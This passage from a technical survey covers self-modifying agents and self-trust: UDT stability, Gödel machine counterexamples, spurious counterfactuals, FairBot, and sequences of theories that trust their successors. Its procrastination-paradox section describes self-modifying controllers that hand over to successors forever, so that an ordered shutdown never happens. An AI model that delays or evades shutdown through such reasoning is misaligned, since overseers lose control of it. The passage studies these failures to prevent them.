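- Soldering in the rule is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then braking anyway. The world does not reward or punish the change itself.
- The agent expects "whatever my calculation of the best pair of actions picks for the later situation" to do at least as well as the best specific pair.
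- It is certain that the best response to the later situation, considered alone, is also the response that belongs to the best pair.
- It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

The proof compares the modification with acting normally:

1. By the second assumption, soldering in the rule is worth the same as pretending to solder now and braking later.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and any response later.
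3. By the third assumption, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later response is whatever the pair calculation picks.
4. By the fourth, the agent can replace the pair calculation with its usual calculation for the later situation alone.
5. By the fifth, it already knows that it will use that calculation, so this condition adds nothing. The best ordinary action now is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

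The agent must know in advance how good its choice will be when a box falls, but it doesn't have to predict the choice itself. The paper compares this to knowing the value of your next chess move before knowing the move. The argument also relies on the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which P can handle only approximately and no computer can calculate. The theorem further assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start.

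The theorem gives conditions under which a design lasts, but it does not require the agent's prior to be right, so a mistaken belief can last too. It uses the agent's own probabilities to calculate every expectation, whether or not they are accurate. A controller that is wrongly certain its shutdown routine will finish can satisfy all five assumptions, and it will have no more reason to change its design than one that knows the routine never finishes.

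### Removing omniscience

Logical induction is the obvious source of more realistic probabilities, but it fits UDT badly. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. UDT also has to consider every state of belief the agent might reach, and a full description of such a state is longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Demski and his co-authors describe Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor, which deals with the second problem.

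In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience* tried to weaken the theorem's assumptions directly. Its first result allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount ε. The proof does not amplify this error, so the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. The next results use a model of learning in which the agent tests hypotheses, each consisting of recommended actions and promised rewards. Under further conditions, the agent's average error over the first N rounds goes to zero as N grows.

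One of those conditions is that the probabilities of the agent's actions in one situation do not depend on what it does in another. The paper offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can settle for stability within a limited set of situations, which may exclude the best outcome. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

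Neither the average nor the exploration suits a safety claim. An error that kills a million people in one round barely affects an average over enough rounds. If driving into the aisle is one of the warehouse robot's possible actions, a robot committed to trying everything will drive into the aisle infinitely many times. The exploration result also assumes that each combination keeps the same average reward forever, which would not be true if people stopped using the aisle after the first collision.

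The results cover an agent and a modified version of itself that share one set of probabilities. The paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, the case that matters for a newly built system.

### A fixed top level, or a second reasoner

Demski wants to find out when humans can justifiably trust AI systems. He has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and the solutions they offer look less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value describes agents better than acting on proofs does. He would prefer proving safety properties of a whole system to proving every action safe, and he would then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

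A correspondent suggested avoiding the problem instead, by fixing the top level of a learning algorithm so that the system never rewrites it, and letting everything below become very capable. It might then be easier to argue that the system ends up with desirable properties. The correspondent thought that current deep learning already fits this description. Demski answered that without understanding the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out agents inside it with their own views about self-improvement, and that knowing what the system would converge to doesn't help much, because convergence takes too long in any interesting case. The correspondent replied that a good enough guarantee would have to show that such inner agents are contained.

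If the top level never changes, as proposed, no agent has to approve a successor to it, and people can judge it once, from outside. But they still have to judge whether it is right, and whatever it builds or trains at lower levels may need approval too.

Demski has since made decision theory a secondary concern and turned to a model closer to what happens in AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. Demski asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem does not apply here, because it covers only a single inductor and its own later beliefs.

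The inductor over T shows how hard the question can be. Suppose the human inductor uses PA and the AI's inductor uses T. T gives the same answer as PA on every claim PA can settle, so both inductors approach the same probabilities on those claims. The human inductor can observe many correct predictions from the AI's inductor, and it has good reason to trust the AI's inductor about whether the warehouse program ever fails. But those predictions are not evidence about whether Search halts, and on that claim the AI's inductor is certain and wrong. If the human inductor also trusts the AI's inductor on that claim, it will accept a shutdown routine that never finishes.

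## Which proof-based designs need true theorems

Whether an agent that acts on proofs needs a sound theory depends on the claims it acts on, and often on whether the programs it reasons about halt. A consistent theory with a little arithmetic can trace the run of any program that halts, so it never proves anything false about the program's output, even if one of its axioms is false. Some designs that assume soundness could therefore rely on consistency alone. However, the best-known guarantee that assumes only consistency needs more than consistency.

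### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. At the start it has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites, using a set of axioms A that the program stores. The axioms cover:

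- how the hardware's memory changes from one step to the next
- the rewards for inputs and the costs of actions
- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds
- arithmetic, calculus, probability and the handling of strings
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program's own code
- the utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the machine's life

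The proof searcher produces a candidate program, called switchprog, together with a proof. It is looking for a target theorem, which concerns a switch and a time t₁ in the near future:

utility if the switch is on at t₁ > utility if the switch is off at t₁.

If the switch is on, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite everything, even the proof searcher, except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. If the switch is off, the machine continues its current program and keeps looking for better rewrites. Only an instruction named check() can turn on the switch. When a proof ends in a target theorem, check() makes sure there is enough time left before t₁, turns on the switch, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog.

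Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system", every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. Schmidhuber first observes that leaving the switch off includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the comparison takes future alternatives into account. He then argues that if the current rewrite were not the best choice, the searcher could not have proved that it was, because the formal system is consistent.

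That last step, concluding that the rewrite is better, assumes that A's target theorems are true. Consistency guarantees only that A does not also prove their negations.

### A consistent machine that makes a bad rewrite

The following counterexample is new to this report. Suppose the machine runs forever, its environment is deterministic, and all but one of its axioms are true. Let M be its mathematical axioms, which cover arithmetic, calculus and probability. Let Hunt be a program that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 from M and halts if it finds one, just as Search does for PA. Hunt never halts, because M is true.

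The one false axiom is "Hunt halts". M does not refute it, by Gödel's second theorem. The true axioms about the machine and its environment don't refute it either, because one can define every state of a computable machine within M, so describing the machine adds no new arithmetic. The whole system A is therefore consistent. (Hunt looks for a contradiction in M and not in PA because M may be strong enough to prove PA consistent.)

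The environment makes a single offer. At time t₁ it accepts a rewrite that sets the machine to running Hunt, and it pays 10 when Hunt halts. If the machine keeps its current program it gets 1, and no later rewrite can earn it more. The proof searcher finds this proof:

1. Staying is worth 1.
2. Rewriting is worth 10 if Hunt halts.
3. Hunt halts.
4. So rewriting is worth 10, which is more than staying.

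Line 4 gives a target theorem. The machine turns on the switch, runs Hunt forever and gets 0. Theorem 4.1 implies that this rewrite was better than not rewriting, but it was worse.

Observation would not have helped, because no finite run refutes "Hunt halts". Schmidhuber's machine has an instruction that adds a theorem stating the current contents of its memory, so it can prove that Hunt is still running, but this doesn't rule out Hunt halting later.

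### When consistency is enough for the machine

Suppose instead that the machine stops at a fixed step, say one trillion, and that A correctly and completely describes a deterministic machine and environment. A target theorem is then a bounded claim that can be settled by following both alternatives to the end and adding up the rewards, so if A is consistent, any target theorem it proves is true.

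The false axiom now does no harm. A still proves that Hunt halts, but it also proves that Hunt does not halt within its first trillion steps, and therefore that the offer is worth nothing.

However, the rewards must come from events within the machine's life. Theorem 4.1 allows any formalisable utility function, including one that awards 10 if Hunt ever halts, even after the machine's last step. With that function, the counterexample also works for a short life.

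When outcomes depend on chance, the machine has to compare expected values, which a computer may only be able to approximate. "Rewriting is worth more than staying" is a Σ1 claim, because good enough approximations will eventually confirm it if it is true. "Rewriting is worth at least as much as staying" is Π1, because good enough approximations will eventually refute it if it is false. Schmidhuber offers this weaker claim as an alternative target theorem, and consistency is enough to trust a proof of it. With the original target theorem, the only mistake a consistent A can make is to prove a rewrite better when the two options are exactly equal.

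The same is true of an endless life if rewards have a known maximum and count for less by a fixed factor at each step, because the distant future then hardly matters. Without such discounting, the machine needs a stronger guarantee. Σ1-soundness would have prevented the bad rewrite, since "Hunt halts" is a Σ1 claim. But if both alternatives keep gaining and losing reward forever, "rewriting is worth more" means that from some point on, the running total from rewriting stays ahead by at least some fixed margin. That is a Σ2 claim, and a Σ1-sound theory can prove false Σ2 claims.

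### What Schmidhuber can reply

Schmidhuber can fairly reply that he assumes the axioms describe the machine correctly. He presents the hardware axioms as a specification of how the hardware actually works, and he says the proof-building instructions make it "impossible to insert an incorrect theorem" into a proof, which is so only if the axioms are true. On this reading, A is sound, the theorem's conclusion follows, and the mistake is in the stated hypothesis rather than the design. The mistake still matters to anyone who wants to build such a machine, because a designer could meet the stated condition by showing that A is consistent and still get the bad rewrite.

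Schmidhuber says the machine could not adopt a new utility function that gives unfounded expectations of large rewards, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function. But in the counterexample the utility function never changes, and the unfounded expectation comes from an axiom.

He also grants that real hardware makes errors, and suggests attaching probabilities to theorems. He points out that this avoids some inconsistencies, since an observation does not contradict a prediction that was only probable. But contradictions will then reveal fewer false axioms.

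Schmidhuber says that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites the new program might make, so the difficulty lies in finding the proof. If the new program will also act on proofs in A, the machine may have to show that those proofs can be trusted, and Löb's theorem then limits the machine in the same way that it limits a parent agent. Some rewrites may avoid this problem. The machine only has to prove which option is better, not how good each one is, and Schmidhuber expects this to be easy for a change that merely doubles the speed of a subroutine.

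*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to a scheme in which a language model improves itself. The scheme's designers supply the axioms as data that the model cannot change, so they, too, would have to show that the axioms are more than consistent.

### Agents that must not predict their own actions

An agent can also choose badly when all its theorems are true. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that can take either 5 or 10. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if I take this action, I get that much" and picks the action with the highest amount. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent's theory proves that it will not take the 10, the theory therefore proves "if I take the 10, I get 0", which Benson-Tilsen calls a spurious counterfactual.

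Löb's theorem can produce one. Suppose the agent's search would find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0", if one exists, before it reaches the useful theorem about getting 10, and suppose the theory can prove this.

1. If the theory proves that the agent takes the 5, it also proves that the agent does not take the 10.
2. It then proves "if I take the 10, I get 0".
3. The agent finds this theorem first, compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
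4. So if the theory proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. The theory can prove this implication by following the first three lines, and by Löb's theorem it then proves that the agent takes the 5.

The agent does take the 5, and its theory has proved nothing false.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that uses a remedy proposed by Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing anything, the agent checks for each action whether its theory S proves that it will not take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe". If the rule works as intended, S contains no such proofs, so the agent never takes an action for this reason. S then proves at most one payoff for each action, because if it proved two different payoffs, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action.

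Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, this is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action. He still finds it unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also doesn't know whether such an agent would delete the rule if it could.

Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent if it proved that the agent will not take some action. After a reader objected, he changed "inconsistent" to "unsound". "Inconsistent" is correct for an agent that always halts because it searches only proofs up to a fixed length. If this agent finds a proof that it will not take an action, it takes that action. Its run is finite, so S can also prove that it takes the action, which contradicts the first proof. If S is consistent, then there is no such proof within the agent's length limit.

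Slepnev's own agent, however, has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a given program ever halts, and so whether a statement has a proof of any length. The argument still works for the first action on the agent's list, because S can check any proof about it. It fails for the second action, which the agent takes only if there is no proof about the first, because S cannot confirm by calculation that no proof exists. Commenters on the post worked out that with two actions the rule requires S + Con(S) to be consistent. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012), which writes out the proofs for a version of the agent that uses PA, likewise assumes that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

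PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" does not meet this condition. Suppose Slepnev's agent uses this theory, T, and has two possible actions.

1. T proves that T is inconsistent, and so that T proves every statement, including "the agent does not take the first action".
2. T therefore proves that the rule makes the agent take the first action. So T proves that the agent does not take the second.
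3. T is in fact consistent, so it does not prove that the agent does not take the first action.
4. The oracle finds nothing against the first action but reports a proof about the second, so the agent takes the second.

The warehouse robot drives into the aisle without comparing any consequences if that is the second action on its list. With a third action on the list, it is enough that S + Con(S + Con(S)) is consistent, and each further action adds another level of nesting to this condition. A Σ1-sound theory satisfies all of these conditions.

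### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could then be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. This protects it from exploitation, but adding even a comment to one copy's code ends the cooperation.

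*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. PA can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the two FairBots cooperate. Slepnev first showed this.

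The programs cooperate because they find the proof, so the result does not depend on PA being sound. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA + Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. Both theories contain PA, which already proves that the programs cooperate.

FairBot's safety is a separate guarantee. Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". They give many of their agents unlimited time to search for proofs and model each of these agents as a formula of arithmetic. Such an agent cooperates if its formula is true and defects if it is false. A modal agent is one whose choice depends only on which statements about the players' behaviour are provable. How strong an assumption FairBot's safety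 requires depends on which opponents it may meet.

| Opponent | What FairBot's theory must be | What can happen with a weaker theory |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always halts | Consistent | An inconsistent theory proves that every opponent cooperates |
| A program that may run forever, where no answer counts as defection | Σ1-sound | The opponent looks for a contradiction in PA before cooperating. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that it cooperates, but it never answers |
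| A modal agent with unlimited proof search | Σ1-sound | The opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The same theory again proves that it cooperates |
| Any formula of arithmetic | Sound | The opponent cooperates only if PA is not Σ1-sound. PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound and proves that it cooperates |

Σ1-soundness is enough for modal agents because any claim about their choices combines statements of the form "this has a proof" using "and", "or" and "not". Such a claim is at most Π2.

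FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof in PA + Con(PA) that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second test can only make PrudentBot cooperate less often, so a mistake in the stronger theory cannot make PrudentBot exploitable.

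No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. FairBot with limit k looks for a proof of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though it may seem that each would wait for the other until it ran out of proofs, and then defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

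Critch's theorem concerns a claim p(k) about a number k. Suppose a theory proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For proof systems that are easy to check, Critch expects any f that grows faster than the number of digits in k to be enough.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks proof length in characters. It first proves a single statement that covers all large k, and this proof has a fixed length. Applying the statement to a particular k requires writing out k, which adds roughly as many characters as k has digits. When k is large, the resulting proof fits within the limit.

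For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k. Critch extends the result to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will, provided each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer source code. The two programs can be written in different programming languages.

Critch states that the bounded FairBot is unexploitable but does not say what this assumes about the proof system. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study the same kind of program, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and assume that its proof checker is sound. If the checker follows the rules of its theory, they need only assume that the theory is consistent, because they want to rule out DUPOC cooperating while the opponent defects, and an opponent that has defected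 has halted.

They also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a large enough limit on proof length defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds like the friendlier program. A short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The bad result comes from a true theorem, as it did with the agent that took the 5.

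*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that two FairBots cooperate and neither player can gain by switching to another program. Only the second claim depends on whether the theorems are true. If FairBot's theory wrongly proved that a defecting program cooperates, a player could gain by switching to that program.

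### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their system rewrites its own code but tests each change instead of proving it useful. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to write and edit code. In each round, an agent from an archive studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version then attempts a benchmark of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because it may lead to something better. After 80 rounds, the system had raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot.

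This design has no formal theory, so the distinction between consistency and soundness does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a system with a higher benchmark score is better at coding and therefore better at improving itself. Even a consistent theory with a false axiom is a stronger basis for a safety claim, because it can prove that a rewritten program never enters a bad state, whereas a benchmark covers only the tasks in it.

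Later systems changed how selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier system, agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the more recent Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, so a bad change that passes the tests can affect how it makes every later change.

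## Can successor agents be consistent and still believe falsehoods?

If each agent must give its successor a weaker theory, the weaker theories eventually run out. One idea for avoiding this is to use an infinite sequence of theories, in which each theory proves that the theorems of the next one are true. The first agent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, the next uses T₂, and so on. No theory has to prove that its own theorems are true. Logicians and AI researchers have built several such sequences. In some of them, every agent is consistent but believes a falsehood, which is harmless for some goals and ruinous for others.

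Below, one theory "trusts" another if it proves uniform reflection for it.

### Why the simplest version collapses

Let Tₙ be PA plus the axioms saying that Tₙ₊₁ is trustworthy. This definition is circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory's axioms. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies this definition.

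Every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so if T₀ contained a contradiction, raising every index in its proof by one would give a contradiction in T₁. T₀ can prove this implication. Because T₀ trusts T₁, it also proves that T₁ is consistent. So T₀ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

Raising the indices takes some care, since a proof may do arithmetic with them. Löb's theorem gives the same result without it:

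1. Suppose PA proves "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Therefore every Tₙ is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning. It therefore proves "if PA proves that they are all inconsistent, then they are", and by Löb's theorem it proves that they are all inconsistent.
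5. T₀ contains PA, so it proves that T₁ is inconsistent. It also proves that T₁ is consistent, which is a contradiction.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers a family of truth predicates in which each applies to sentences containing only later predicates from the family. The theory of these predicates can prove the soundness axioms of the sequence above, so it collapses too.

### Herreshoff's guard

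Marcello Herreshoff repaired the sequence by attaching a condition to each axiom, so that Tₙ is PA plus "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then Tₙ₊₁ is to be trusted". (ZF is ordinary set theory without the axiom of choice.) For any particular n, PA can check the condition by calculation. If ZF is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁ completely. But PA cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n, and the collapse depended on that general claim.

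Albert Visser had published essentially the same construction in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh give a version of his consistency proof, which begins by reasoning inside ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. The condition fails at n, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus reflection for PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds reflection for that, and so on up to T₀.
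3. ZF proves that every theory obtained in this way is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", and equally "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
4. Now step outside ZF. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could confirm that by calculation. It would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory has no false Π1 theorems. T₁ proves the same about T₂, and so on.

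However, every one of these theories proves that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to all of them. The condition then holds for every n, so each enlarged theory trusts the next original one unconditionally. It also proves the next enlarged theory consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ refuted "ZF is consistent", ZF would have to be inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom. PA can prove this as a general statement about all n, so the enlarged theories are inconsistent for the same reason as those in the first sequence. Each original Tₙ therefore refutes "ZF is consistent".

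An agent using T₀ therefore believes that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and that trust will break down at the version with that number. But for any specific version, it can prove that trust does not break down there. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the construction as a technical success and did not recommend it as a way for a real agent to think. The theories in the construction prove a falsehood and have only nonstandard models.

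### One good decision and one bad one

That verdict is right for some goals but too harsh for others. Although "ZF is inconsistent" is a false Σ1 claim, the theories are consistent, so all their Π1 theorems are true.

Suppose the warehouse controller uses T₀ and its goal is to keep the robot out of the aisle forever. It considers handing over to a faster version that uses T₁ and acts only on T₁-proofs that its actions keep the robot out. T₀ trusts T₁, so the controller can prove that handing over is safe. If a bounded calculation settles what the new version does, this is a Π1 claim, and it is true because T₀ is consistent and proves it. The new version can approve a third in the same way, and so on forever, so the robot never enters the aisle despite the controller's mistake about set theory.

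Suppose someone orders a shutdown, and the goal is that the motors eventually lose power. At each step the current version can either cut the power or hand over to the next version. It hands over only if it finds, within its time limit, a proof in its own theory that the power will still go off. Otherwise it cuts the power. Version 0 reasons like this: "The next version will either cut the power or hand over. If it hands over, it will have found a proof in T₁ that the power goes off, and what T₁ proves is true. Either way the power goes off, so I can hand over." Version 1 reasons the same way about version 2. The argument is short and grows only slightly as the version numbers get longer, so if later versions get slightly more time, each finds it and hands over, and the motors run forever.

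Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Their agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. They formalise the paradox for an agent with an axiom saying its own theory is sound, but the reasoning requires only enough trust in the successor, which Herreshoff's theories provide. They add that almost the same paradox affects the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its successor's theorems are true. It therefore never finds the argument for waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle protects an agent with this goal, so anyone who removes the obstacle has to check that the paradox has not come back.

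A deadline removes the problem, as it does for other "eventually" claims. Discounting also helps. Fallenstein and Soares give later steps less weight, with the weights adding up to a known finite total, and require a proof that the new action is worth at least as much as the default. As with the Gödel machine, this is a Π1 claim if the values are computable. When a later shutdown is worth less than an immediate one, "I can always do it next step" no longer shows that waiting is as good.

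They also find another difficulty for the Gödel machine, which must prove that rewriting itself is strictly *better* than continuing unchanged. If it continues unchanged, it keeps the same theory, which it cannot prove consistent. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine might approve any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that continuing unchanged would lead to the best possible outcome.

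### Sound theories that trust each other less

A goal of the "never" kind does not require the false belief about ZF. Fallenstein, working with Paul Christiano, kept the condition but weakened what follows it: "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The proof that these theories are consistent is almost the same as before. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true, so all the theories are sound. The argument that Herreshoff's theories must reject set theory fails here because it needs each theory to trust the next about the Σ1 claim "ZF is inconsistent", and these theories trust each other only about Π1 claims.

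Each successor is still slightly weaker than its parent, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But no successor is weaker than PA. Fallenstein compares the theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals, which measure roughly how long an induction a theory can justify. These ordinals never rise from parent to successor, and they cannot keep falling forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectures that they equal PA's from the start.

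An agent can also trust its successor's claims that something will eventually happen (Σ1 claims). Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, built an endless sequence of Σ1-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ1-sound. Each theory consists of elementary arithmetic plus a false sentence stating both that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 claim and how many times a reflection principle can be iterated. So even Σ1-sound agents can share a false belief.

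Successor agents don't have to believe falsehoods. Łełyk and Walsh describe a construction that works over any sound theory, including PA. Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound", provided that every Σ1 claim with a proof numbered up to n in a certain stronger theory is true. The stronger theory is Σ1-sound, so this condition always holds, and a program can confirm it by searching until it finds an example for each claim. The added axioms are therefore all true, and the theories are sound. An agent with the goal "answer every request" could use this sequence of theories forever, because trusting a theory's Σ1 claims entails trusting its Π2 claims.

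The shutdown now works, even though each version can still use the argument for waiting. If version 0 hands over, it has proved in a sound theory that the motors will lose power, so they will. Some version must therefore fail to find the argument in time. To confirm that its theory contains the axiom about its successor, a version has to wait for all those examples, and the wait can exceed its time limit. When that happens, the version cuts the power. This may happen absurdly late, so anyone who wants the robot stopped should still set a deadline.

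### Where endless trust becomes impossible

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay settled the case of consistency in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman. A program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. But if the theories are consistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that each theory proves the next consistent. The Löb argument against the first, unguarded sequence shows why, because the only fact it used about that sequence was that PA could prove this statement. Every working construction therefore needs something like Herreshoff's condition, which holds at each step but cannot be proved for all steps at once.

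With 2-consistency even that doesn't help. A 2-consistent theory has no false Σ2 theorems, and it remains consistent when one adds any true Π2 sentence to it. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Let D be the statement that such a program exists. The proof works inside elementary arithmetic plus D:

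1. Take a program that lists such a sequence, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.
2. "From T₁ onwards, each theory proves the next 2-consistent" is a true Π2 claim, because it says that for every n there is a proof.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it remains consistent when one adds that claim.
4. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with the claim, this says that the sequence starting at T₁ is another example, so D holds.
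5. So D is consistent with T₀, and therefore with elementary arithmetic.

Elementary arithmetic plus D now proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false. The argument doesn't work for 1-consistency because a 1-consistent theory only has to be compatible with true Π1 sentences, and the claim in line 2 is Π2.

The theorem does not apply to Herreshoff's sequence because its theories are not even 1-consistent. For agents with sound theories, the theorem limits which goals they can pass on this way. "From some point on, the robot never enters the aisle" is a Σ2 claim, and no computable sequence of sound theories lets each agent trust its successor about all Σ2 claims. An agent may still be able to trust its successor about one particular Σ2 claim.

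Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov asked whether such a sequence of theories could exist if it were too complicated for any ordinary program to produce. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the theories. If the description picks out a program for each theory's axioms, and each theory proves that there is a next program and that its theory is 2-consistent, then not even a computer with a halting oracle can produce the sequence. If the description gives the axioms directly, some such sequences exist, and their definitions are only slightly more complicated than those of sequences a program can produce. A parent agent has to give its child a program, so the negative answer is the one that matters for agents.

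Pakhomov and Walsh prove a stronger result for claims about every infinite sequence, such as "whatever requests an attacker keeps sending, the robot eventually returns to its dock". They consider theories whose theorems of this form are all true, written in the language of second-order arithmetic, which can express statements about sets of numbers. There is no infinite sequence of such theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems of this form are all true. Walsh uses results of this kind to explain why the theories that mathematicians actually study can be ranked in a single order of strength, when artificial ones need not be.

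### One theory with an unknown number

Fallenstein found a way for all the agents to use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this method parametric polymorphism. The theory, Tκ, extends PA with new axioms and a symbol κ for some fixed but unspecified number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Induction shows that these axioms are true for every value of κ:

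1. If κ is 0, the new axioms say nothing, so they are true.
2. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then all the theorems of Tκ are true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1. The axioms say that the theorems of Tκ hold with n in place of κ, which is what line 2 established. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

Tκ doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. It proves "if κ is greater than 0, then Tκ is consistent", but it can't prove that κ is greater than 0.

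Suppose the controller acts only on a proof that the robot will stay out of the aisle for κ steps, and is considering handing over to a version with the same rule and the same theory. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the handover takes one step, which the controller can prove safe directly. The new version will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, from which the axiom lets the controller infer safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding the handover step brings the total to κ. So the controller can approve the new version, which can approve another in the same way, and so on indefinitely. The designers know that the theorem holds for every κ, so they can conclude that the robot is safe forever, but the controller can conclude only that it is safe for κ steps.

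This also works for some claims beyond Π1. "The next κ requests will all get an answer" is a suitable goal as long as every version answers one request before it hands over. A version that hands over without answering one can count on only κ − 1 answers. If κ is 0, a version has no guarantee that what its successor proves is true. It therefore cannot prove that it may leave the shutdown to its successor, and so it cuts the power itself.

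Each version is at least as strong as its parent, but none can prove more about ordinary arithmetic than PA does, because the new axioms add nothing when κ is 0. The designers also have to restate every goal in terms of κ, and it is unclear what an agent would take κ to be.

### An implementation in higher-order logic

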